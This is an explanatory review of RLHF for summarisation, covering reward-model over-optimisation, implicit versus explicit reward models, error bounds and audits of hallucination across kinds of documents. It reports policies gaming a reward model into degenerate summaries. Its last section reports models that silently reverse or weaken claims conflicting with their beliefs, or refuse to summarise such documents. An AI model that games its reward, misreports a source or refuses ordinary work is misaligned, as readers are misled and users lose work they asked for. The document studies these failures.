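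Stiennon and colleagues tested an earlier version of their smaller reward model by training a series of policies against it with different KL penalties. They asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and used the reward model's scores to predict how often labellers would prefer the policy's. The predicted and actual preference rates both rose with light training, but with more training the actual rate fell while the predicted rate kept rising. Eventually the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

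The paper prints summaries from a policy whose average log ratio to the supervised model was 250, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Several contain the phrase "stubbornly postponees" and end with "pls halp". The researchers say these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, but some details look wrong. One poster's own TL;DR describes a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks, while the policy's summary describes a girlfriend who snoops through personal things. At least six of the summaries mention some attempt at a compromise, but none of the posters' TL;DRs for those posts does.

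The KL penalty makes such summaries expensive. With β at 0.05, an average log ratio of 250 costs 12.5 points of reward. Three policies trained against the same reward model show how strongly the setting affects the result:

| β | Average log ratio to the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

The penalty also encourages variety, which helps stop the policy from producing only one type of summary. But it applies only during training, on the training posts, so nothing in the method keeps the policy close to the supervised model when it later summarises an unfamiliar document.

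Distance from the supervised model is also an imperfect measure of over-optimisation. When best-of-N sampling and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model.

Training the reward model on new comparisons can make the policy's new summaries familiar to it. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by earlier feedback-trained policies. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers still fell from 69.7% on the supervised model's summaries to 62.3% on the final policy's. Labellers also agreed with each other less often about the final policy's summaries, so part of the fall is probably because those summaries were harder to choose between.

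ROUGE did worse, with its agreement with labellers falling from 57% to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers also sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the smaller supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked at a smaller number of samples, and at a much lower level, than when they chose with a reward model. A rising ROUGE score is therefore poor evidence that a policy is improving, even when improvement is judged by human preference.

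### The reward model implied by DPO

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but the policy also serves as an implicit one, with the change in a summary's log probability during training acting as its reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how well implicit reward models and explicit ones, which output a score directly, rank unfamiliar answers.

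The researchers trained explicit and implied reward models on each of three sets of chatbot preferences, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On familiar data, the explicit reward model did better in 52% of the experiments, about what chance would produce. On unfamiliar data, it did better in over 90%. The implied reward models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

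These datasets differed in both their prompts and their answers, so the researchers tested the two changes separately, using a 2-billion-parameter model. They changed the prompts by training on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and testing on its comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. They changed the answers by keeping the same set of prompts and having other models respond. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

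The difference between the two kinds was small compared with the effect of the training data. The next table shows how accurately 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on chatbot preferences judged OpenAI's summary comparisons.

| Training data | Explicit | Implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' choices between two chatbots) | 58.7% | 55.2% |
| HH-RLHF (people's choices between chatbot answers) | 55.2% | 56.5% |
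| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's choices between models' answers) | 62.5% | 60.6% |

All six figures are below the roughly 70% that Reddit-trained reward models achieve on such data, and four are closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Knowing which chatbot answers people like seems to be of limited help in judging summaries. But the models were small, and larger ones may transfer better.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming.

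Their explanation is that an explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. The implied reward depends more on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording may not change it for a paraphrase, or may even lower it.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the implied reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose answer is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implied reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. It produced no correct routes, so it had learned to recognise good answers without learning to write them.

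Explicit reward models are sensitive to wording too. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, changes inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Leading reward models became much less accurate after even minor changes, and some did significantly worse than guessing. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions. When judging summaries, a reward model this sensitive could score a correct statement below an incorrect one because of its phrasing.

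How much these differences affect the finished policies is less clear, since DPO, PPO and GRPO had almost the same win rates on news in the 2026 experiments with Llama. Lin and colleagues did find an effect on instruction following when they used reward models to label new training pairs over two rounds. The policy trained with the explicit reward model's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the other policy.

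### Translated posts and overconfident scores

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on OpenAI's comparisons. They translated posts and summaries separately, from English into French, Spanish and German, to make them unfamiliar. They measured the model's agreement with labellers and its calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and how often it agrees with them. If it is 85% confident in a group of choices but only 65% match the labellers', the error for that group is 20 points.

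| Post | Summaries | Agreement with labellers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced agreement more than three times as much as translating the posts did. Some of the loss may come from mistakes in the automatic translation, since these could change which summary is better.

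The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Slight damage to the summaries reduced the reward model's agreement with labellers faster than its confidence, which made it overconfident. With heavy damage, its confidence fell as well. The model was therefore most at risk of overconfidence on summaries that were only somewhat unfamiliar.

Overconfidence in the reward model can weaken the effect of the KL penalty. When the model is 85% confident that one summary is better than another, their rewards differ by 1.73, compared with 0.62 at 65% confidence. With β at 0.05, a difference of 1.73 can offset an increase of about 35 in the log ratio, while 0.62 can offset only about 12. An overconfident reward model can therefore move the policy much further towards a summary than the labellers' choices would justify.

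The results for damaged posts are more worrying for faithfulness. Even when the posts were replaced entirely with random words, the reward model's agreement with labellers and its confidence fell less than the researchers expected. They concluded that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. Nobody can check a summary against random words, so much of this reward model's agreement must have come from the summaries alone. Fluency, length and plausible detail can be judged that way, but spotting a wrong date requires the document. This was one small model from 2023, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

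Such a reward model can appear robust on unfamiliar documents because its scores depend little on them. Its agreement with labellers on news could be misleading for the same reason, and ruling this out would take a further test that changes only the facts in a summary.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text automatically, treating low scores for both summaries as a sign of it. Given one English and one translated example, the method ranked the translated one as less familiar 73% of the time for summaries and 63% for posts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the method is a weak safeguard against unfamiliar documents.

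### Unfamiliar prompts in a 2025 training recipe

In the RLHF stage for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the reward model's training data, to avoid the instability that unfamiliar prompts caused. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because the reward model's scores were less reliable there than automatic checks. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the model's result on a 2025 mathematics exam by 2%.

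This protects the training run, but it also means RLHF gives the policy no direct practice on other kinds of document. If the preference data contains no hospital records, for example, the policy's summaries of them depend on what carries over from its training on other text.

The team compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smaller ones responded more to an answer's style than to its overall quality, while the larger ones were less easily misled. Overall scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose with model size from 92.0 to 95.2. Reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies after RLHF, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best policy. A developer would therefore still need to test the policy's summaries, even if the reward model did very well on a benchmark.

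### A mathematical bound on reward errors

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved an upper limit on the difference between how well a policy appears to do in an evaluation and how well it would do by the true reward. The limit is the sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error** arises because developers test the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers. It shrinks as they test more.
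- **Reward-shift error** arises because the reward model learned from different prompts and answers from those the policy meets and writes.
- **Clipping error** arises because developers often cap extreme log ratios in the KL penalty to keep training stable, which slightly changes the objective.

The reward-shift term is the one that concerns unfamiliar text:

reward-shift error ≤ C × √L

L is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it was trained on, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. C is a coverage coefficient, which grows when prompts and answers that are common when the policy is used are rare in that data. C is at most the product of a coefficient for the prompts and one for the answers, so the effects of unfamiliar documents and unfamiliar summaries can multiply.

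Suppose that legal documents make up 1% of the text used to train the reward model but half of the documents people want summarised. The coefficient for the documents is

√(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) = 5.0

If the reward model's typical error, √L, is 0.05 on familiar data, the limit rises to 0.25 even if the summaries are of a familiar kind. If legal documents make up only 10% of the documents in use, the coefficient is 1.35 and the limit is 0.07. If the training data contains no legal documents, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The same is true of any other kind of document missing from the training data.

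The coefficient for the summaries can also be too large for the limit to be useful. If a reward model had learned only from the supervised model's summaries, a policy with an average log ratio of 14 would have a coefficient of at least e^7, or about 1,100. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so the limit would be informative only if √L were below about 0.001. The error for real policies may be far smaller than this worst case, and the 2020 reward model had also learned from earlier policies' summaries. The theorem is more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting their size.

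The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever the reward model is supposed to predict. If that is labellers' preference, even a perfect reward model would score inaccurate summaries as leniently as the labellers do.

Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data that more closely resembles the documents the policy will be given and the summaries it will write. Adding more of the same kind of data helps less. In 2020, doubling the number of Reddit comparisons raised the reward model's agreement with labellers by only about 1.1%. More Reddit comparisons could lower the error on familiar posts, but they would also make legal documents an even smaller share of the training data, which would raise the coverage coefficient.

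## Error counts in current models' summaries across kinds of document

The limit that Tang, Chen and He proved depends on how common a kind of document is in the reward model's training data. Developers of commercial models rarely publish that data, so outsiders cannot calculate the limit. They can still give a finished model different kinds of document and count the errors in its summaries.

In a typical audit, people or a checking program compare each sentence or claim in a summary with the document and mark the unsupported ones. Krishna and colleagues' raters did much the same with clauses. Some audits also record important information that the summary leaves out.

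A model's error rate reflects all of its training, including pretraining, human feedback and anything later. The audits of news, bills, medical records and fiction did not compare each model with a matching version trained without human feedback, so they cannot show whether feedback caused the errors or prevented others.

### What an error rate counts

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations, or statements the transcript did not support, in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%).

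The average note had 29 sentences, so this comes to 0.42 hallucinations per note. If the errors had fallen on sentences at random, the share of notes with at least one would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 = 35%

The real share was probably lower, because a few experiments produced many of the errors. Even so, for equally faithful models, a study that counts summaries with errors can report a far higher rate than one that counts sentences with errors. This may help explain why published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation.

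The omission rate has a different denominator, the number of sentences in the transcripts. The doctors judged that GPT-4 had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590, or 3.45%. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and by that definition 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall.

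### Ways of approximating unfamiliar text

To rule out memorisation, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked nine writers for 25 short stories that had never appeared online. They used perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, to check how new the stories were. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6 on Meta's Llama-2-7B, while the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is in that model's training data, scored 1.3.

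The model had clearly not memorised the stories, but it may have learned a lot about fiction from other books. Perplexity did not correlate (0.00) with how faithful the writers judged the summaries to be.

Newly published books also serve as unfamiliar text for a while. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on novels from 2023 and 2024, but models released since then may have been trained on those novels or on reviews of them.

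Other researchers test models on specialist documents. But a subject unfamiliar to most readers may still be common in pretraining data, since many medical papers and laws are online. Specialist documents also differ from news in ways besides subject, and researchers usually hire different people to check their summaries.

Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, tried to estimate how much pretraining data came from each field. They gave a model only an article's title, asked for an overview, and measured how much of the article's wording appeared in the overview. They also searched for each article's topic in C4, a collection of web text that Google used to train its T5 models. Both methods suggested that pretraining data contained more about the news stories than about the medical articles or legal bills.

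News articles had an advantage in the overview test. They had about a third as many sentences as the other documents, so an overview of a given length could reproduce a larger share of each article.

Less common languages are another way to test models on unfamiliar text, but a model may read and write them less well whatever the kind of document. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, report that models were less faithful in Arabic than in English when other models wrote prompts designed to provoke errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical studies, of which 87% used only English text and only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions or patient groups involved in its development.

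All of these methods show what was in the pretraining data more reliably than what was in the feedback data. Legal bills, for example, could be common in pretraining but missing from the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### News, legal bills and medical articles

Ramprasad and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model, summarise 50 documents from each of three fields. They hired two experts per field to mark unsupported sentences: linguists for news, attorneys for bills and doctors for medical articles.

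| | News | Legal bills | Medical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per document | 26.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Unsupported sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Unsupported share | 12.8% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Agreement between experts on sentences (Cohen's kappa) | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The specialist documents did not lead to more errors. The error rate for medical articles was less than a third of the rate for news, even though those articles were three times as long. Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5, but the pattern across fields was similar. Google trained Flan-T5 on supervised examples rather than human preferences, so the pattern does not seem to depend on preference training, although two models are limited evidence.

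News summaries contained more additions from outside the article than summaries in the specialist fields, where errors were more often misreadings of something in the document. For example, one news article about a prize-winning book referred to its author only as Silberman, and the summary called him "Jeffrey Silberman", although his first name was Steve.

Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more about news in pretraining, and so had more outside information to add. If they are right, a model's familiarity with a subject can make its summaries less faithful. They also point to copying from the source, which was most common in the summaries of medical articles. Summaries with more copying were clearly more accurate in news (correlation 0.61) but only slightly more accurate in medicine (0.16), where there were few errors to explain.

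The medical articles were not typical of their field, because the researchers used only documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens to fit the models' limits. This left about 200 medical articles, compared with 22,000 news articles. The doctors and attorneys also seldom marked the same sentences as their colleagues. Cohen's kappa is automatically lower when errors are rare, but a value of 0.11 still means the count for medicine is much less certain than the one for news.

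Some of the experts also commented on summaries that contained no misreadings but were still misleading, for example because they turned a specific statement into a general one. Counting unsupported sentences may not catch this problem.

### Overgeneralised findings in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions generalised by leaving out a quantity, using the present tense or making a recommendation.

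Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 abstracts contained one, for each of three ways of asking for a summary.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
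| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

For five of the six models, asking for accuracy produced more generalised conclusions than the simple request did. But lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Subject had a large effect, but the most likely reason is that the medical abstracts were worded more cautiously, which left more caution for a summary to lose, rather than that the text was unfamiliar. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 88 of these already contained a generalised conclusion. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries added 33 generalised conclusions across both groups, 30 of them in summaries of the medical abstracts.

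Experts who summarise the same material can keep that caution. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, but the odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The researchers tested whether the summaries were faithful to the articles, not whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so some of those claims may be true.

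How safe a subject looks can therefore depend on the measure. GPT-3.5 made few errors on medical articles when Ramprasad and colleagues counted unsupported sentences, but in the later study it increased the number of generalised conclusions in medical summaries from 20 to 34.

### Short stories and novels

Readers of fiction often have to work out what the text does not state. Subbiah and colleagues ran three models in December 2023 and January 2024, and had the nine writers evaluate the summaries of their own stories. The writers judged everything correct in 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of Llama-2-70B's. Claude 2.1's figure excludes two stories that it refused to summarise.

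Even the 44% may overstate how faithful the summaries are. Most of the writers later marked individual errors, and they found an average of 0.89 factual errors per summary in those they had given the top score for faithfulness.

Many errors concerned what characters did or felt. One story ends on a mountain with the words "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died, but the summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. The sentence uses only common words, so the mistake probably has little to do with vocabulary or subject.

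Subbiah and colleagues labelled the features of each story that might make it difficult. Each figure below averages the writers' scores, from 1 to 4, for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and analysis.

| Stories | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable narrator (15) | 3.45 | 3.29 | 2.60 |
| Unreliable narrator (10) | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| Told in order (18) | 3.29 | 3.05 | 2.56 |
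| With flashbacks (7) | 3.61 | 3.32 | 2.50 |

All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, but flashbacks did no clear harm. These differences are small given how few stories were tested. Length had no significant effect on the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for stories of up to about 10,000 tokens. This is better evidence about length than a comparison between news and medical articles, because the stories are all one kind of writing.

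Kim and colleagues studied summaries of whole novels rather than stories. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new books and had them check 3,158 claims from 130 summaries. The models summarised the books in pieces of different sizes and then combined the summaries.

| Model | Tokens read at once | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
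|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52.0% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful by a wide margin, but its summaries contained about 23 claims each, so the average summary had two that the book did not fully support. Only five of the 130 summaries had no faulty claims.

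About half of the unfaithful claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no sentence in the book directly contradicts them. For example, one summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business. A reader has to infer that this is wrong from the fact that the father bribes people to get his son the job he wants.

Reading more of a book at once seems to have reduced some errors and also changed the kinds of error models made. Readers criticised the order of events in about a third of summaries by the two models that took in long passages, compared with 46% to 62% for the other three. But at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, although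 GPT-4 Turbo read about 50 times as much text at once.

Most of the models also sometimes confused characters with people named in the pages at the back of the book, such as the dedication or the author's biography. Testing a model on extracts without these pages would not reveal this error.

### The same consultations with different prompts

The wording of a request can matter more than the kind of document. Asgari and colleagues varied the prompt or the sequence of steps while using the same 25 consultations and the same version of GPT-4. With one structured prompt, the notes contained 9 hallucinations and 138 omissions. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, the notes contained 54 hallucinations and 235 omissions. Errors in the list may have carried over into the notes, as happened with the summaries of book passages in 2021.

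A revised version of the structured prompt reduced the omissions to 84 and the major hallucinations from 4 to 1. It told the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to preserve quantities.

The number of hallucinations therefore varied sixfold even though the subject, length and model stayed the same. By comparison, the error rate for news was about three times the rate for medicine in the experiment by Ramprasad and colleagues. If a study of clinical notes and a separate study of news find different error rates, the difference may come from the prompts rather than the kind of document.

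The overall rate of 1.47% is an average across good and bad set-ups of GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues say their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The revised prompt still produced notes with 3.4 omissions each, counting minor ones, and another set-up, which filled in fixed headings for an electronic record, produced notes with 2.2. The researchers were testing prompts for their own product, and they used practice consultations rather than real ones.

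Results are very different for other medical documents. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for summaries of operations to remove blood clots in stroke patients. About three quarters of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body or the wrong blood vessel. The models were small and open, so the rates are not comparable with GPT-4's, but they suggest that "medical text" is too broad to have one error rate, since a consultation contains few codes like "M1" and "A1" that a model can confuse.

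### Summaries for doctors, patients and payers

A model asked for plain language could paraphrase more and so make more mistakes. To test this, Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise records of 200 clinical trials. Each summary had three versions, one for healthcare providers, one for patients and one for the organisations that pay for treatment. The prompts asked for 150 to 200 words and told the models to use only the information in the record.

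One person scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six qualities. The average was 2.73 for statistical claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Because the scores were whole numbers, at least 45% of the summaries must have received the lowest score on that last quality, even though the prompt included an instruction not to go beyond the record.

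The scores differed little between audiences. Summaries for patients tended to score slightly worse on unsupported claims, which fits the idea that paraphrasing adds risk. But the 51 summaries were spread over three audiences and three models, so each combination had only five or six, too few to detect a moderate difference.

Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a program that estimates whether the record implies each sentence. The program's scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the human scores for unsupported claims, so the larger sample does not show whether the audience affects such claims.

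These summaries seem much less faithful than the medical summaries that Ramprasad and colleagues studied, even though they come from newer models. The source documents may be part of the reason. A trial record lists the treatment, the number of participants and the results, but may not explain how the drug works. If a model adds an explanation from its pretraining, the summary is easier to follow and the explanation may well be true, but the record does not support it. Williams also scored whole summaries, whereas Ramprasad and colleagues counted sentences.

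### Short passages, long documents and newer models

Errors are also common in some summaries of short, ordinary text. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 people check 750 summaries that ten models wrote of 75 passages, most of them between 106 and 380 words long. 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained a clear error.

The benchmark tests difficult cases in fairly familiar text, so these are not general error rates. The researchers chose passages whose summaries several automatic checkers had disagreed about, and some of the passages were written to trick a model, for instance by describing two unrelated people with the same profession. The researchers also removed many passages about sport because the annotators did not know the European terms.

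The models' ranking depended on what counted as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when Bao and colleagues counted only clear errors. It fell to seventh, with 83% of its summaries affected, when they also counted doubtful cases and additions that were true or reasonable. Someone who wants helpful background and someone who needs a strict record of the document could reasonably choose different models.

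The passages came from an older set of 1,000 documents belonging to Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by the share of their summaries that its own checking program classes as hallucinated. By late 2025 the best models had such similar scores on the older set that the company replaced it. The new set has more than 7,700 documents of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology.

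Hallucination rates were much higher on the new documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The strongest general models were not the most faithful summarisers in this test. Vectara does not explain why, but models trained to reason at length may draw more conclusions of their own, which the prompt told them not to do.

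Vectara changed the length, difficulty and subject of the documents together, and also revised the prompt, so the overall rise cannot be attributed to any one change. Among the new documents, error rates were consistently higher for complex documents, such as a technical manual for a computer chip, than for simple ones, such as a personal essay about panic attacks. Rates also varied by subject and generally rose with length. Complex documents may also be longer, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of each factor.

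Part of the increase with length could occur because longer summaries have more sentences that might contain an error. The leaderboard counts summaries with errors rather than sentences with errors, and it allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as its document. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing an error, whatever the document, a five-sentence summary would have a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-sentence summary would have a 26% chance.

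The error counts also depend on how accurate the checking program is. An earlier version was right 55% of the time on the difficult cases in FaithBench, compared with 50% for guessing. If the program is also inaccurate on long or technical documents, some of the higher error rates for those documents could be due to its mistakes.

Models released since these tests are not necessarily more faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised more than the earlier GPT-4 and Llama 2 models.

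## Experiments that trace unfaithful summaries to preference training

Researchers can find which stage of training causes a model's errors by testing versions saved at successive stages on the same documents. An error count for the finished model alone cannot show this. Pardis Sadat Zahraei and three colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made this comparison for two families of open models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They looked for summaries that change a claim because it conflicts with what the model has learned.

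### Ordinary documents with unusual claims

A short report that recommends putting babies to sleep on their backs is familiar in both form and content. If it recommends putting them on their stomachs instead, the subject, vocabulary and layout stay the same, but the claim contradicts current medical advice. Searching the training data for the topic would not reveal this difference. A familiar kind of document can also have an unusual tone, as in a furious letter about a late parcel.

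Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents to isolate the effect of the claim. Each document is a template of about 264 words that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair are identical except that one claim agrees with what models generally accept and the other conflicts with it. The claims fall into three groups:

- 386 pairs concern safety, such as health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes.
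- 248 pairs concern harmless facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth.
- 306 pairs concern contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis.

The researchers asked 22 models, counting versions saved at different stages, to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged the summaries. Qwen counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The unfaithful categories were weakening the claim, calling it false, adding a correction, treating the document as fiction, refusing to summarise it, and reversing the claim without telling the reader.

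### The faithfulness gap

The main measure is a subtraction:

faithfulness gap = faithful rate on agreeing documents − faithful rate on conflicting documents

Llama-3.1-70B summarised 95.7% of the agreeing documents faithfully and 69.6% of the conflicting ones, a difference of 26.1 percentage points. In 276 pairs, only the summary of the agreeing document was faithful, and in 30 pairs, only the summary of the conflicting document was faithful.

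Lack of ability does not explain why the models summarise documents that conflict with their beliefs less faithfully. Every model summarised at least 94.5% of the agreeing documents faithfully, and the conflicting ones are neither longer nor harder to read. The average gap in faithfulness between the two kinds of document was close to zero on contested questions, where models have no firm belief, but it was 16.8 points on facts and mathematics and 30.7 on safety.

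The gap ranged from 3.8 points, for a supervised model trained without safety data, to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tested in May 2026. In each of the five model families that had finished models in two sizes, the larger model had the larger gap.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 7.2 points (8B) | 26.1 points (70B) |
| Tulu-3 | 23.2 points (8B) | 31.4 points (70B) |
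| OLMo-3 | 11.6 points (7B) | 21.0 points (32B) |
| Gemma-3 | 10.7 points (12B) | 13.5 points (27B) |
| Aya Expanse | 14.3 points (8B) | 21.1 points (32B) |

The researchers suggest that larger models encode stronger beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably. But size cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama-3.1-70B but had a gap of only 15.8 points. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one.

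The gap also counts refusals the same as other failures. A refusal is unhelpful, but it does not mislead the reader about the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 19.4% of the conflicting documents, and these refusals made up more than half of its failures. Without them, its gap would be about 13 points.

### Before and after preference training

The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu-3, a family of open models, by training Llama 3.1 further. The institute released the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The developers of OLMo-3 did the same.

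| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 23.2 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points | 31.4 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points | 11.6 points |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 points | 24.7 points | 21.0 points |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every case, and the final stage never brought it back to where it had been before.

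Tulu-3 70B changed most on the safety documents. During DPO, the share of faithful summaries of conflicting documents fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share with reversed claims rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A reversed summary of the report on babies' sleep would describe the study as recommending that babies sleep on their backs. Readers would notice the change only if they checked the document.

The share of reversals depends on the set-up. The 46.9% figure comes from a test that included the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Without that instruction, reversals rose from 3.9% to 27.2% during DPO, and the model more often called the claim false, something readers can at least see.

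The researchers also tested every saved version of OLMo-3 7B on the same summaries, rather than having each version write new ones. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and measured how much the document raised each summary's probability under each version. On safety documents, the preference for faithful summaries fell at the DPO stage and then partly recovered. Even at the lowest point, the model favoured the faithful summary more than half the time.

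### Where the Tulu 3 preferences came from

The Tulu 3 preference data contains no human ratings. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, list 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For most prompts, several models wrote answers and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating was marked as preferred, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer as rejected. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the ratings cost about $10,000.

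The data for the smaller model also included 19,890 pairs that needed no ratings. For each pair, GPT-4o relaxed one requirement in a prompt, and the answer to the relaxed prompt served as the rejected answer to the original. People wrote some of the prompts, including those from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

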